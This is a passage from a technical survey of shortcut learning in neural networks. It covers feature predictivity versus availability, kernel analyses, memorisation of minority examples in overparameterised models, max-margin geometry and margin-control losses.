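| 11 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 52.9% | 51.9% | 49.9% | 99.5% |

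SGD did best between nine and eleven factors, so an optimiser that is less prone to simple solutions elsewhere does not necessarily learn a complex rule more easily. Muon might have done better with a lower learning rate, because its best rate at these factor counts was always the lowest one that Zhang and Liu tried.

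## A less predictive feature that is easier to extract

In the XOR model, the shortcut is less reliable than the rule but easier to learn, and one choice of data determines both properties. The theory of gradient starvation also combines them into a single number for a feature's strength. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data in which they could set the two separately, to find out how far ease of learning can make up for unreliability. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

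### Two features with separate settings

Each example starts with a label $y$ and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their means are $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 in the main experiments. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, so its predictivity is

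$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big)=\Phi(\mu_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a mean of 1.28, and 0.85 needs a mean of 1.04.

The network receives an input with 100 coordinates instead of the two numbers:

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha_i$ is the feature's *amplification*. Increasing it makes the input change more when $z_i$ changes, but $z_i$ predicts the label exactly as well as before.

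*Nesting* changes availability without changing scale. The generator passes a feature's part of the input through a fixed random network of tanh layers, and a classifier has to undo those layers to recover the feature. This is closer to the complexity that Shah and colleagues measured by counting linear pieces.

### Reliance beyond what is optimal

Even the best possible classifier would make some use of a shortcut that carries extra information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the optimal classifier for the two hidden numbers, which is linear and has weights proportional to $(\mu_s-0.6\mu_c,\ \mu_c-0.6\mu_s)$. With the core feature's predictivity fixed at 0.9, the formula gives:

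| Predictivity of the shortcut | Optimal weight on the shortcut, relative to the core feature | Accuracy of the optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 92.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.41 | 90.7% |
| 0.78 | 0.00 | 90.0% |
| 0.70 | −0.25 | 90.6% |

At 0.78, the shortcut adds nothing beyond what the core feature provides. Below that, it mainly helps by cancelling noise that the two features share, so its weight turns negative.

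To measure a classifier's reliance on the shortcut, Hermann and colleagues test it on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac2n\Big(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\Big),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. A classifier that follows only the shortcut scores $+1$, and one that follows only the core feature scores $-1$. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

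A network can have a positive bias without relying more on the shortcut than on the core feature. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about $-0.67$, so a network that relied on both features equally would have a bias of about $+0.67$. The features have to be equally predictive for every positive bias to mean that the network relies more on the shortcut.

### What the networks relied on

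The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and was trained on 3,200 examples with squared loss. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. Hermann and colleagues report that with enough amplification, networks can favour the less predictive feature. To study the effect of network size, they used one such setting, in which the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times. They found that the bias toward the shortcut grew with depth. A network that followed only this shortcut would score 85%, almost 6 points below the optimum, so relying too heavily on a shortcut can reduce accuracy even on data like the training set.

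With equally predictive features and 32-fold amplification, the bias was also larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in networks with linear units. ReLU and tanh networks showed a bias with only one hidden layer, while linear networks were nearly unbiased across the settings. In the nesting experiments, where both features had the same amplification, networks favoured the less deeply nested feature.

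Hermann and colleagues also turned the two hidden numbers into pictures. A circle stood for the shortcut and a square for the core feature, and each shape's colour showed the value of its feature. The square covered 400 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, and the circle covered between one and five times that area. When the two features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative area. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if it was less predictive. Area thus acts much like amplification, possibly because a ResNet-18 averages its last layer of feature maps over the whole image. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, so the same effect could make backgrounds more available.

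A test with photographs used new training sets drawn from Waterbirds, in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the background predicted it at varying rates. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell on those where they disagreed. Both changes were much larger than the optimal classifier's. CelebA showed the same pattern, with the label "attractive" as the core feature and smiling as the other feature.

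Hermann and colleagues infer from this that the background is more available than the bird, since predictivity alone can't explain the network's behaviour. But the optimal classifier is given the type of bird and background in each image, while the network had to learn to recognise both from about 1,200 photographs. If it often misidentified the bird, relying on the background would be sensible. Being hard to recognise is arguably part of what makes a feature less available, but the comparison can't show whether the network's behaviour comes from having too few photographs or from a bias that would remain with many more.

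Directly changing the backgrounds gives stronger evidence. Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise to it. Each change led the network to rely more on the bird, even when the background predicted the label equally well in training. The same happened when they trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

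### The kernel analysis

To explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues analyse very wide networks with one hidden layer as kernel methods. For a kernel $k$ and inputs with density $p$, an *eigenfunction* $\phi$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda\,\phi(x)=\int k(x,z)\,\phi(z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

The trained network's output is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues, so these determine what it can learn. If each class has almost no spread, nearly all inputs lie at one of two points, $c$ and $-c$, where $c=(a_1\mu_1,\,a_2\mu_2)$ and $a_i$ is the scale of feature $i$. The linear kernel, $k(x,z)=x\cdot z$, then has a single such eigenfunction,

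$$\phi(x)=\frac{c\cdot x}{\|c\|^2}.$$

The ReLU kernel is $\|x\|\,\|z\|\,h(u)$, where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. Hermann and colleagues replace the exact function $h$ by $0.265\,(1+u)^2$, which gives two eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues:

$$\phi_1(x)=\frac{\|x\|}{\|c\|}\cdot\frac{1+\cos^2\angle(x,c)}{2},\qquad \phi_2(x)=\frac{c\cdot x}{\|c\|^2}.$$

The function $\phi_2$ has opposite signs on the two classes and $\phi_1$ has the same value on both. With labels of 1 and 0, the network's output is

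$$f(x)=\tfrac12\big[\phi_1(x)\,\phi_1(c)+\phi_2(x)\,\phi_2(c)\big].$$

Hermann and colleagues measure how much the output depends on each feature's scale by multiplying feature $i$ by $b_i$ in the coefficients $\phi_1(c)$ and $\phi_2(c)$, without changing the eigenfunctions. They compare the new output function with the old one using their normalised inner product, which equals 1 if the two functions are proportional. The *sensitivity* $\zeta_i$ to feature $i$ is the derivative of this product with respect to $b_i$ at $b_1=b_2=1$. If the derivatives for the two features are equal, Hermann and colleagues compare higher derivatives until they differ.

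In the linear network, there is only one coefficient, so rescaling a feature multiplies the whole output by a constant. The normalised product remains 1 and every derivative is zero. In the ReLU network, rescaling can change the balance between $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. The two features first differ in the ninth derivative, where

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=5670\,q^4(1-q)^4(2q-1),\qquad q=\frac{a_1^2\mu_1^2}{a_1^2\mu_1^2+a_2^2\mu_2^2}.$$

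The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and mean, which is the more amplified feature if the means are equal. Taken at face value, the formula implies that amplifying a feature by a factor of 1.24 makes up for a drop in its predictivity from 0.9 to 0.85.

The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, and the underlying effect is tiny. If two features start out equal and one doubles in scale, the normalised product falls by only about one part in four million, according to the formulas. An effect this small does not easily explain the large biases in the experiments.

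The assumption of almost no spread is a more serious problem. If every input lies next to its class centre, either feature alone classifies everything correctly, and the mean $\mu_i$ no longer measures predictivity. It becomes a second scale factor, which is why only the product $a_i\mu_i$ appears in the result. Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting the exact ReLU kernel to 50 examples per run, and the direction of the bias matched the theory. In that test, however, each feature's standard deviation was 0.01, a tenth of the smallest mean, so both features were still perfectly predictive. The theorem therefore explains a bias towards the feature that separates the classes more widely, but not why a network would follow a feature that is wrong more often.

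### Why an "unbiased" linear network can still starve a feature

A linear network can have a sensitivity of zero and still give the two features unequal influence. In the formula for the linear eigenfunction, the features' contributions at the class centre are in the ratio $a_1^2\mu_1^2$ to $a_2^2\mu_2^2$. If the means are equal and the scales are 4 and 1, the ratio is 16 to 1, as in the earlier example of a strong feature beside a weak one. The sensitivity is still zero because it measures only whether rescaling changes the *shape* of the output function, and in this construction a linear network can produce only one shape.

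The linear networks in the experiments were nearly unbiased in a more useful sense, and noise is the likely reason. When two features are noisy and there are more examples than coordinates in which they vary, only one linear function minimizes the squared loss. Doubling a feature's scale halves its best weight and leaves every prediction unchanged, so amplification affects only how quickly gradient descent reaches that function. In the 16-to-1 example, both features determine the label exactly, so many different pairs of weights fit equally well, and the learned weights keep the ratio set by the gradients.

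A ReLU network can fit noisy examples in many more ways than a linear one, so the fit it reaches may depend on scale even when the data would determine a linear network's fit. This would explain the difference between activation functions without the kernel theorem, but Hermann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Measuring availability from the network's kernel

Lim and colleagues object to the assumption of almost no spread because the clusters in real data sets are wide. Their analysis of clustered data also shows how quickly a linear network learns each direction. In the case described earlier, a cluster with share $\pi$ of the data and internal variance $\sigma^2$ has the eigenvalue $\sigma^2+\pi$. The table sets these eigenvalues beside the final weights:

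| Standard deviation within clusters | Share of the data | Eigenvalue (speed of learning) | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.05 | 1.00 |

In both cases the network learns the direction of the larger cluster faster, so the shortcut corresponds to a top eigenfunction of the kernel. But the gap in speed is widest for tight clusters, where the final weights are equal. A large eigenvalue shows that a network will learn a feature early, but how much of that advantage lasts depends on the spread of the data. Lim and colleagues add that the comparison no longer holds when the cluster centres lie at very different distances from the origin, because a greater distance always raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight.

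They turn this idea into a measure of availability for real images. Let $K$ contain the network's tangent kernel for each pair of training images, and let $g$ list a value of $+1$ or $-1$ for each image. The availability of the labelling $g$ is

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. It is high when a training step on one image also moves the output in the right direction on other images with the same value of $g$.

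For Waterbirds and CelebA, Lim and colleagues defined the shortcut label as the label that a trained ResNet-18 gave to most test images in each group, rather than as the background or the person's sex. For Waterbirds, the shortcut label is "waterbird" only if a waterbird appears over water, so it differs from the true label on about 1% of training images. The shortcut label was more available than the true one, but by only 0.015 to 0.026 on average, depending on the data set and the loss. On Colored MNIST, where the shortcut label is the colour itself, the difference was 0.07 to 0.10. Because the shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA came from the network's own predictions, the only real finding on those data sets is the small difference in availability.

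Two further experiments fit the measure better. In one, the shortcut was a small patch in the corner of a digit image, and its availability rose as the patch grew from 1 to 49 pixels, much as area increased the bias for the circle. In the other, which used dark cats and bright dogs, the colour-based label was more available than the true one to an untrained ResNet-18, whose predictions then followed colour. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label was more available, and the predictions followed that instead. Availability therefore depends on both the network and the data set, and earlier training can change it.

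The measure failed when the data contained several shortcuts. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Its final predictions were closer to the background than to the true label, yet the background had lower availability throughout training. Landbirds make up most of the training set, so the network first learned the shortcut of predicting "landbird" for every image, which is right 78% of the time. These predictions match the true labels more often than the background labels, which raised the true labels' availability. The network only later came to rely on the background, which agrees with the true label on 95% of images, so a measure of what the network learns first can miss this shortcut.

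### The features with the most variance

For two-layer ReLU networks, the top directions of the kernel are related to the directions in which the raw data vary most. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, prove a limit on how far the two can differ. For $N$ centred inputs of length 1, let $\delta$ be the gap between the eigenvalues of the leading directions of the data and the rest, and let $r$ be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. The sine of the largest angle between the leading directions of the data and those of the (approximated) kernel is then at most

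$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{1+(N-1)r^2}{\delta}.$$

The limit is useful if the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. If the data include near-duplicates, $r$ is close to 1, and the formula is informative only if the gap exceeds about 48% of the total variance. Few image data sets would meet that condition.

In their Colored MNIST experiment, Li and colleagues coloured 90% of the digits below 5 red and 90% of the others green. Colour explained 25.43% of the variance in the images, and digit class explained 16.61%. The network picked up colour first during training, and the digit came to dominate only later.

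The imbalance between colour and shape is much larger than the gap between these two percentages. Because colour and class usually agree, colour alone makes the average images of the two classes differ by about 0.8 times as much as those of the two colours. Class would therefore explain $0.8^2\times25.43\%\approx16.3\%$ of the variance even if shape contributed nothing. Almost all of the 16.61% is colour variance counted a second time, and the shapes that distinguish the classes account for well under 1%.

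Li and colleagues model training as a game to explain why some networks later shift from the shortcut to the core feature. Each example is a player that can help train either the part of the network that computes the core feature or the part that computes the shortcut. Its payoff is how much the next update lowers its own loss. Once the shortcut part is well trained, examples gain more by helping to train the core part, but only if enough others in the same batch do the same.

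With full-batch gradient descent, every update averages over all the examples, so the few that push the core part are outweighed by the rest. With small random batches, several of those few sometimes land in the same batch, where they get a high payoff and lead other examples to push the core part too. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every example ends up pushing the shortcut part with full-batch training and the core part with small batches.

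Much depends on these assumptions, because the two parts must exist, and stay largely separate, before the game begins. In a network with 32 units in its last hidden layer, Li and colleagues found three units used to recognise the digit and a different one used to recognise the colour. Chance could explain the lack of overlap, as with the photographs of Qiu and colleagues.

They also trained a network on slightly noisy Colored MNIST with full batches and with batches of 128. Both versions fitted the training set perfectly. On new data with the same link between colour and class, the full-batch network scored 97.10% and the small-batch network 98.06%. Colour alone would give 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal about shape. Small batches also allow many more updates in each pass through the data, which could explain the one-point difference without any game. There is stronger support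 from runs across several batch sizes and noise levels, where smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias and random noise in the images increased it.

### Low frequencies in photographs of textures

Strength and predictivity also conflict in photographs with no artificially added shortcut. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) split images into frequency components, from low frequencies, which carry gradual shading, to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Most of an image's energy is in the low frequencies, so they are highly amplified features in Hermann and colleagues' sense.

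Fine texture distinguishes the classes in photographs of tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, but networks trained from scratch got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies. When Şirin and colleagues removed these frequencies from both training and test images, accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. On tissue samples, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%. Accuracy on images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, rose by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, accuracy on ordinary images rose by only 0.6 points.

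The higher frequencies were therefore enough for better predictions, but the networks had been underusing them. Removing the strong components also enlarged the weak ones, because Şirin and colleagues rescaled each version of the data to a standard variance before training. Lowering the resolution had the opposite effect. For ground surfaces, the lowest frequency's contribution to accuracy grew from 28% to 47% when the images shrank from 224 to 56 pixels across.

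Relying heavily on low frequencies was sometimes justified. On galaxy photographs and satellite images, networks also relied mostly on the lowest frequencies, but removing these lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%. The effect of removing them also varied among pretrained models. When only a new last layer was trained on images of ground surfaces, DINOv2's accuracy rose by up to 1.5%, the larger DINOv3's was unchanged at first, and that of CLIP, which had been trained on image-caption pairs, dropped sharply.

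## How model size and the amount of data change which feature is used

Which feature a network uses depends on the size of the network and of the training set as well as on the properties of the features, largely because the two sizes determine how many exceptions to a shortcut the network can memorise. Suppose a shortcut is right on 95% of the training examples. A small network can fit the other 5% only by learning something else that predicts their labels, such as the core feature. A large network can also fit each exception through its accidental details, such as a reflection on the water or the noise in a few pixels. Its training error is then zero, and reducing the loss further does little to make it learn the core feature.

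*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares training with and without noise specific to each input. Without the noise, the inputs contained only a core feature and a shortcut. The model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the core feature and classified new minority examples correctly. With the noise, the model memorised the minority examples and kept relying on the shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small portion of the neurons in deep networks does this memorising, which leads to high training accuracy but poor test accuracy on the minority group.

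### What it costs to memorise an exception

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, built a linear data model that makes explicit how hard it is to memorise training examples. Each input has one core coordinate, one shortcut coordinate and $N$ noise coordinates. The core coordinate follows a normal distribution centred on the label $y$. The shortcut coordinate is centred on $y$ in the majority group and on $-y$ in the minority group. The noise coordinates carry no information about the label, and their combined squared length is about $\sigma^2$ for any $N$.

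When $N$ is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the classifier's weights can therefore raise that example's margin by $c$ while hardly changing any other prediction. This adds $c^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared length of the weights.

Training again favours the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. If $m_i$ is the part of example $i$'s margin that comes from the core and shortcut coordinates, those weights minimise

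$$w_{\text{core}}^2+w_{\text{short}}^2+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \max(0,\,1-m_i)^2.$$

The sum comes from memorisation. For a large training set of $n$ examples, it is much larger than the other two terms, so the classifier relies on whichever feature leaves less to memorise.

Suppose the shortcut has no noise, the core coordinate has variance 1, and a minority group makes up a share $\lambda$ of the data. Among classifiers that fit all $n$ training examples, the smallest squared weight norm is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)\,n/\sigma^2$ when ignoring the core feature and about $0.46\,n/\sigma^2$ when ignoring the shortcut. The second value is the same for any $\lambda$ because the core coordinate is too weak on many examples in both groups. Using the shortcut therefore requires a smaller norm whenever the minority share is below about 13%. At 1%, the squared norm is less than a tenth of what the core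 feature requires.

The best classifier overall combines the two features. When minority examples make up 10% of the data, it misclassifies nearly 60% of new minority examples, while a classifier using only the core feature would misclassify 16%.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for extreme conditions. If at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority group and the shortcut has very little noise, a classifier with enough noise coordinates misclassifies at least two thirds of some group. Without any noise coordinates, a classifier trained with extra weight on the minority group misclassifies less than a quarter of every group. The theorem assumes that the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature, which they acknowledge need not be true of real data. A core feature might be perfectly reliable but harder to compute.

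### Width, reweighting and subsampling

The experiments on photographs used *reweighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight so that every group counts equally. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained small ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the output of a pretrained network through up to 10,000 random ReLU units and trained only the final linear layer.

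| Data and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, widths large enough to fit all the data | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random units | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, enough units to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so selecting on that measure alone would have favored the largest model. In simulations, increasing model size was no longer harmful when the two groups were equally common or when noise replaced the shortcut.

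Reweighting fails in large models because multiplying an example's loss by a constant doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier. The norm needed to memorise examples, discussed above, doesn't depend on these weights either. A small model can't fit every example, so it still makes errors on the minority group, and the extra weight makes training reduce those errors.

*Subsampling* discards majority examples at random until all the groups are the same size, which changes how much a classifier must memorise if it relies on the shortcut. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the shortcut no longer helps at all, and a classifier that ignored the core feature would have to memorise every example. On CelebA, a wide network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and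 11.3%. Strong weight decay also reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models, because it kept them from fitting every training example.

These results don't show that large networks always rely more on shortcuts. With ordinary training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. The minority group barely affected the loss, so training didn't push even small models to learn the core feature. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) likewise found that larger networks did no worse on the rarest groups under ordinary training, and that larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that the benefit of size on Waterbirds is much clearer when the two classes are balanced. Pretraining probably helps by making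 the core feature less noisy, which leaves fewer examples to memorise.

### A shortcut beside a perfect core feature

A classifier often uses the shortcut even when the core feature classifies every example correctly and leaves it nothing to memorise. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show why. They require the core feature to separate the classes linearly and the shortcut to take only two values and be independent of the core feature within each class.

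In the simplest such data, the core coordinate equals $y$, and the shortcut is $2y$ for the majority and $-2y$ for the minority. A margin of at least 1 in both groups requires

$$w_{\text{core}}+2w_{\text{short}}\ge1,\qquad w_{\text{core}}-2w_{\text{short}}\ge1.$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both are $(1,0)$, so the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, however rare the minority group is.

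Now let the core coordinate vary in size. Suppose the hardest majority example still has a core value of 1 in the direction of its label, but the hardest minority example has a core value of 4. The second condition becomes $4w_{\text{core}}-2w_{\text{short}}\ge1$, and the solution changes:

| Classifier | Weights (core, shortcut) | Input margin | Margin of a new example with core value 1 and the shortcut against it |
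|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum margin | (0.4, 0.3) | 2 | −0.2 |

Using the shortcut doubles the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. But the classifier now misclassifies every minority example with a core value below 1.5, none of which appeared in training.

This imbalance arises naturally because a large group is likely to contain harder examples than a small one. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits passed through a random ReLU layer. The more digits the training set contained, the larger the weights that a maximum-margin classifier needed. Let $R$ be the size of the core weights needed for the minority group alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. For a shortcut with values $\pm1$, they prove that

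$$1-2\sqrt{R}\;\le\;w_{\text{short}}\;\le\;\frac1R-1.$$

As the minority group shrinks, $R$ falls towards 0 and the lower limit on the shortcut's weight rises towards 1, which is enough to cancel a margin of about 1 when the shortcut reverses. As $R$ approaches 1, the weight must fall towards 0. The result is less precise for intermediate values of $R$, because the lower limit is positive only when $R$ is below one quarter.

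The same geometry can make a network fail even when the shortcut is uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They trace the failure to a less visible correlation between the label and a difference between two colour channels.

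### The same examples, repeated

Copying a training example doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary, but it does change the path of gradient descent. Nagarajan and colleagues use this to separate the geometry of the data from the number of examples in each group. Let both coordinates be $\pm1$, so that the final classifier ignores the shortcut, and let the minority share be $\lambda$. With an exponential loss and very small steps from zero, the two groups' margins after time $t$ are exactly

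$$m_{\text{maj}}=\log\big(1+2(1-\lambda)t\big),\qquad m_{\text{min}}=\log(1+2\lambda t).$$

The core weight is half their sum and the shortcut weight is half their difference. For $\lambda=0.1$, the shortcut weight is 46% as large as the core weight at $t=10$, 17% at $t=1{,}000$ and 8% at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The ratio falls because the shortcut weight settles at $\tfrac12\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\approx1.1$ while the core weight keeps growing slowly. In the XOR model, the best shortcut contribution approached the same value once the core feature was strong.

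The leftover shortcut weight never changes a decision on these data, because the minority margin is always positive. It makes the classifier vulnerable only if the shortcut becomes stronger in deployment.

To test the effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with the shortcut and one with its reverse, then repeated the copies with the shortcut until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. A fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 both became more sensitive to the shortcut. Repetition added no new information about either feature, so the extra reliance must have come from how often each group appeared in training.

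### Memorising with fewer parameters than examples

A model can memorise a minority of its training examples without being overparameterised. In the linear data of Puli and colleagues, only about 100 of the 1,000 training examples contradicted the shortcut, and a classifier with 300 weights could memorise them using its 298 noise coordinates.

Suppose the weights on the noise are $\gamma$ times the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A minority example's own vector adds about $298\gamma$ to its margin. The other minority examples' vectors shift its margin up or down at random, typically by about $173\gamma$. A majority example's margin gets only the random shift. As the number of noise coordinates increases, the contribution from a minority example's own vector grows in proportion to that number, while the random shift grows only as the square root of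 that number, so memorising the minority does less damage to the majority.

Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier prefers a shortcut that $k$ of the $n$ training examples contradict if $k<n/10$, the shortcut is large enough and there are at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$ coordinates. Its accuracy on new examples that contradict the shortcut is then no better than chance. For a small enough $k$, these conditions can hold with fewer coordinates than training examples, so capacity has to be large relative to the number of exceptions, not relative to the whole training set.

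### Controlling the margins

Spectral decoupling, the penalty on raw outputs, is one member of a family of losses that Puli and colleagues call margin control. Each loss is lowest at some target margin. One version replaces the margin $m$ in the logistic loss by

$$m\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}\right),$$

where $T$ sets the scale. This damped margin peaks at $0.278T$, when $m$ itself is about $1.28T$. Another version mirrors the logistic loss around a chosen margin, so that exceeding the target by some amount costs as much as falling short by it. A third adds a penalty proportional to $\log(1+f(x)^2)$.

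The most demanding comparison gave the methods no information about the groups, either for training or for choosing settings. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| Damped margin | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
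| Mirrored loss | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |

All four margin-control losses did better than ordinary training on every data set. They have little in common except a target margin, so this supports the margin explanation over one specific to spectral decoupling. The CelebA result for ordinary training is especially uncertain, with a standard deviation of almost 6 points.

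The theory behind the remedy doesn't fully cover these networks, because its guarantee requires fewer weights than examples. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can also reach equal margins by following the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. Puli and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which they used throughout, helps select the better solution.

### Features that only wide networks learn

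Extra width can also help a network learn a feature. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) compared wide networks with collections of narrow ones that had at least as many parameters in total. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer on MultiNLI, then used linear regression to predict the activation of each unit in one network's last hidden layer from the activations in that layer of the others.

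Networks with less than half the full width could not reproduce a wide network's features as well as a second wide network could, even when many narrow networks were combined. The gap grew as the networks became narrower. Wide networks also failed to reproduce some features of very narrow ones. Adding the missing features improved the narrow networks' predictions but not the wide network's.

An artificial task suggests how this can happen. Each input contains five signals, $s_1$ to $s_5$, each equal to $\pm1$, and the label is the sign of

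$$s_1+s_2+s_3s_4s_5.$$

The label is the majority vote of $s_1$, $s_2$ and the product of the other three signals. A network can reach 75% accuracy using only $s_1$ and $s_2$. The product is a parity, so it helps a network predict the label only after the network has learned all three of its signals.

Duzgun and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers whose first-layer units respond only when a signal exceeds a fixed threshold. At random initialisation, few units respond to any given signal. In a narrow network, weight decay made the few units that responded to the product's signals stop responding before they became useful. Once a unit stops responding, it receives no gradient that could make it respond again. Networks with 100 or 250 first-layer units reached about 74% test accuracy, the most that $s_1$ and $s_2$ alone allow, while networks with 10,000 or more reached 100%.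 None of 300 networks of width 100 learned the signals in the product.

The threshold makes the effect unusually sharp, and the data contain no shortcut. The example is still relevant to shortcuts because a core feature can have the same all-or-nothing structure. In that case, extra width makes it possible to learn the core feature, although it also makes the exceptions easier to memorise.

### Spare capacity as a hidden penalty

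Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the effect of size in regression, where the label is a number that depends linearly on the core part of the input, plus noise. The shortcut part is correlated with the core part but does not itself affect the label. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace an example's core part with that of an unrelated example and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This is similar to the randomisation test, but uses covariance instead of accuracy.

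Ordinary linear regression with more examples than coordinates has zero reliance on average. Reliance appears when the fit includes a *ridge penalty*, $r$ times the squared length of the weights. A two-coordinate case shows why. Let the core and shortcut coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the label equal the core coordinate. With unlimited data, the weights are:

| Penalty $r$ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Reliance on the shortcut |
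|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

An L2 penalty spreads the prediction over both coordinates because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. A very strong penalty shrinks the whole output, and with it the model's reliance on each coordinate.

A large nonlinear model behaves as if it had such a penalty even when it has none. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network with a fixed random first layer and a trained output layer, with far more hidden units than examples. If there are $D$ input coordinates and $n$ examples, its predictions match those of linear regression with a penalty of

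$$\frac{D}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

when it is trained without any explicit penalty. Here $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function and $\tilde\mu$ the nonlinear part. For 2,000 examples with 800 coordinates, tanh units gave a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the shortcut. With an activation much closer to linear, the penalty was about a tenth as large and the reliance almost zero.

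The proof connects this result to memorisation. The nonlinear part of the random layer gives each training example a nearly private direction, as the noise coordinates do in the model of Sagawa and colleagues. The network can use this direction to fit any remaining error on the example, with a penalty proportional to the square of that error. Minimising the sum of these penalties and the squared weights is equivalent to ridge regression.

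Removing the penalty would not necessarily improve ordinary test performance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per coordinate and uncorrelated core coordinates of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where increasing the penalty still increases reliance on the shortcut. The shortcut helps predict the label as long as the correlation between them holds.

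This is consistent with the finding that strong weight decay reduced worst-group error, because the penalty helped in those experiments only when combined with reweighting. It left errors that the extra weight on minority examples could then reduce. Ridge regression weights every example equally, so the penalty doesn't help in this way.

### When more data pays for a complex feature

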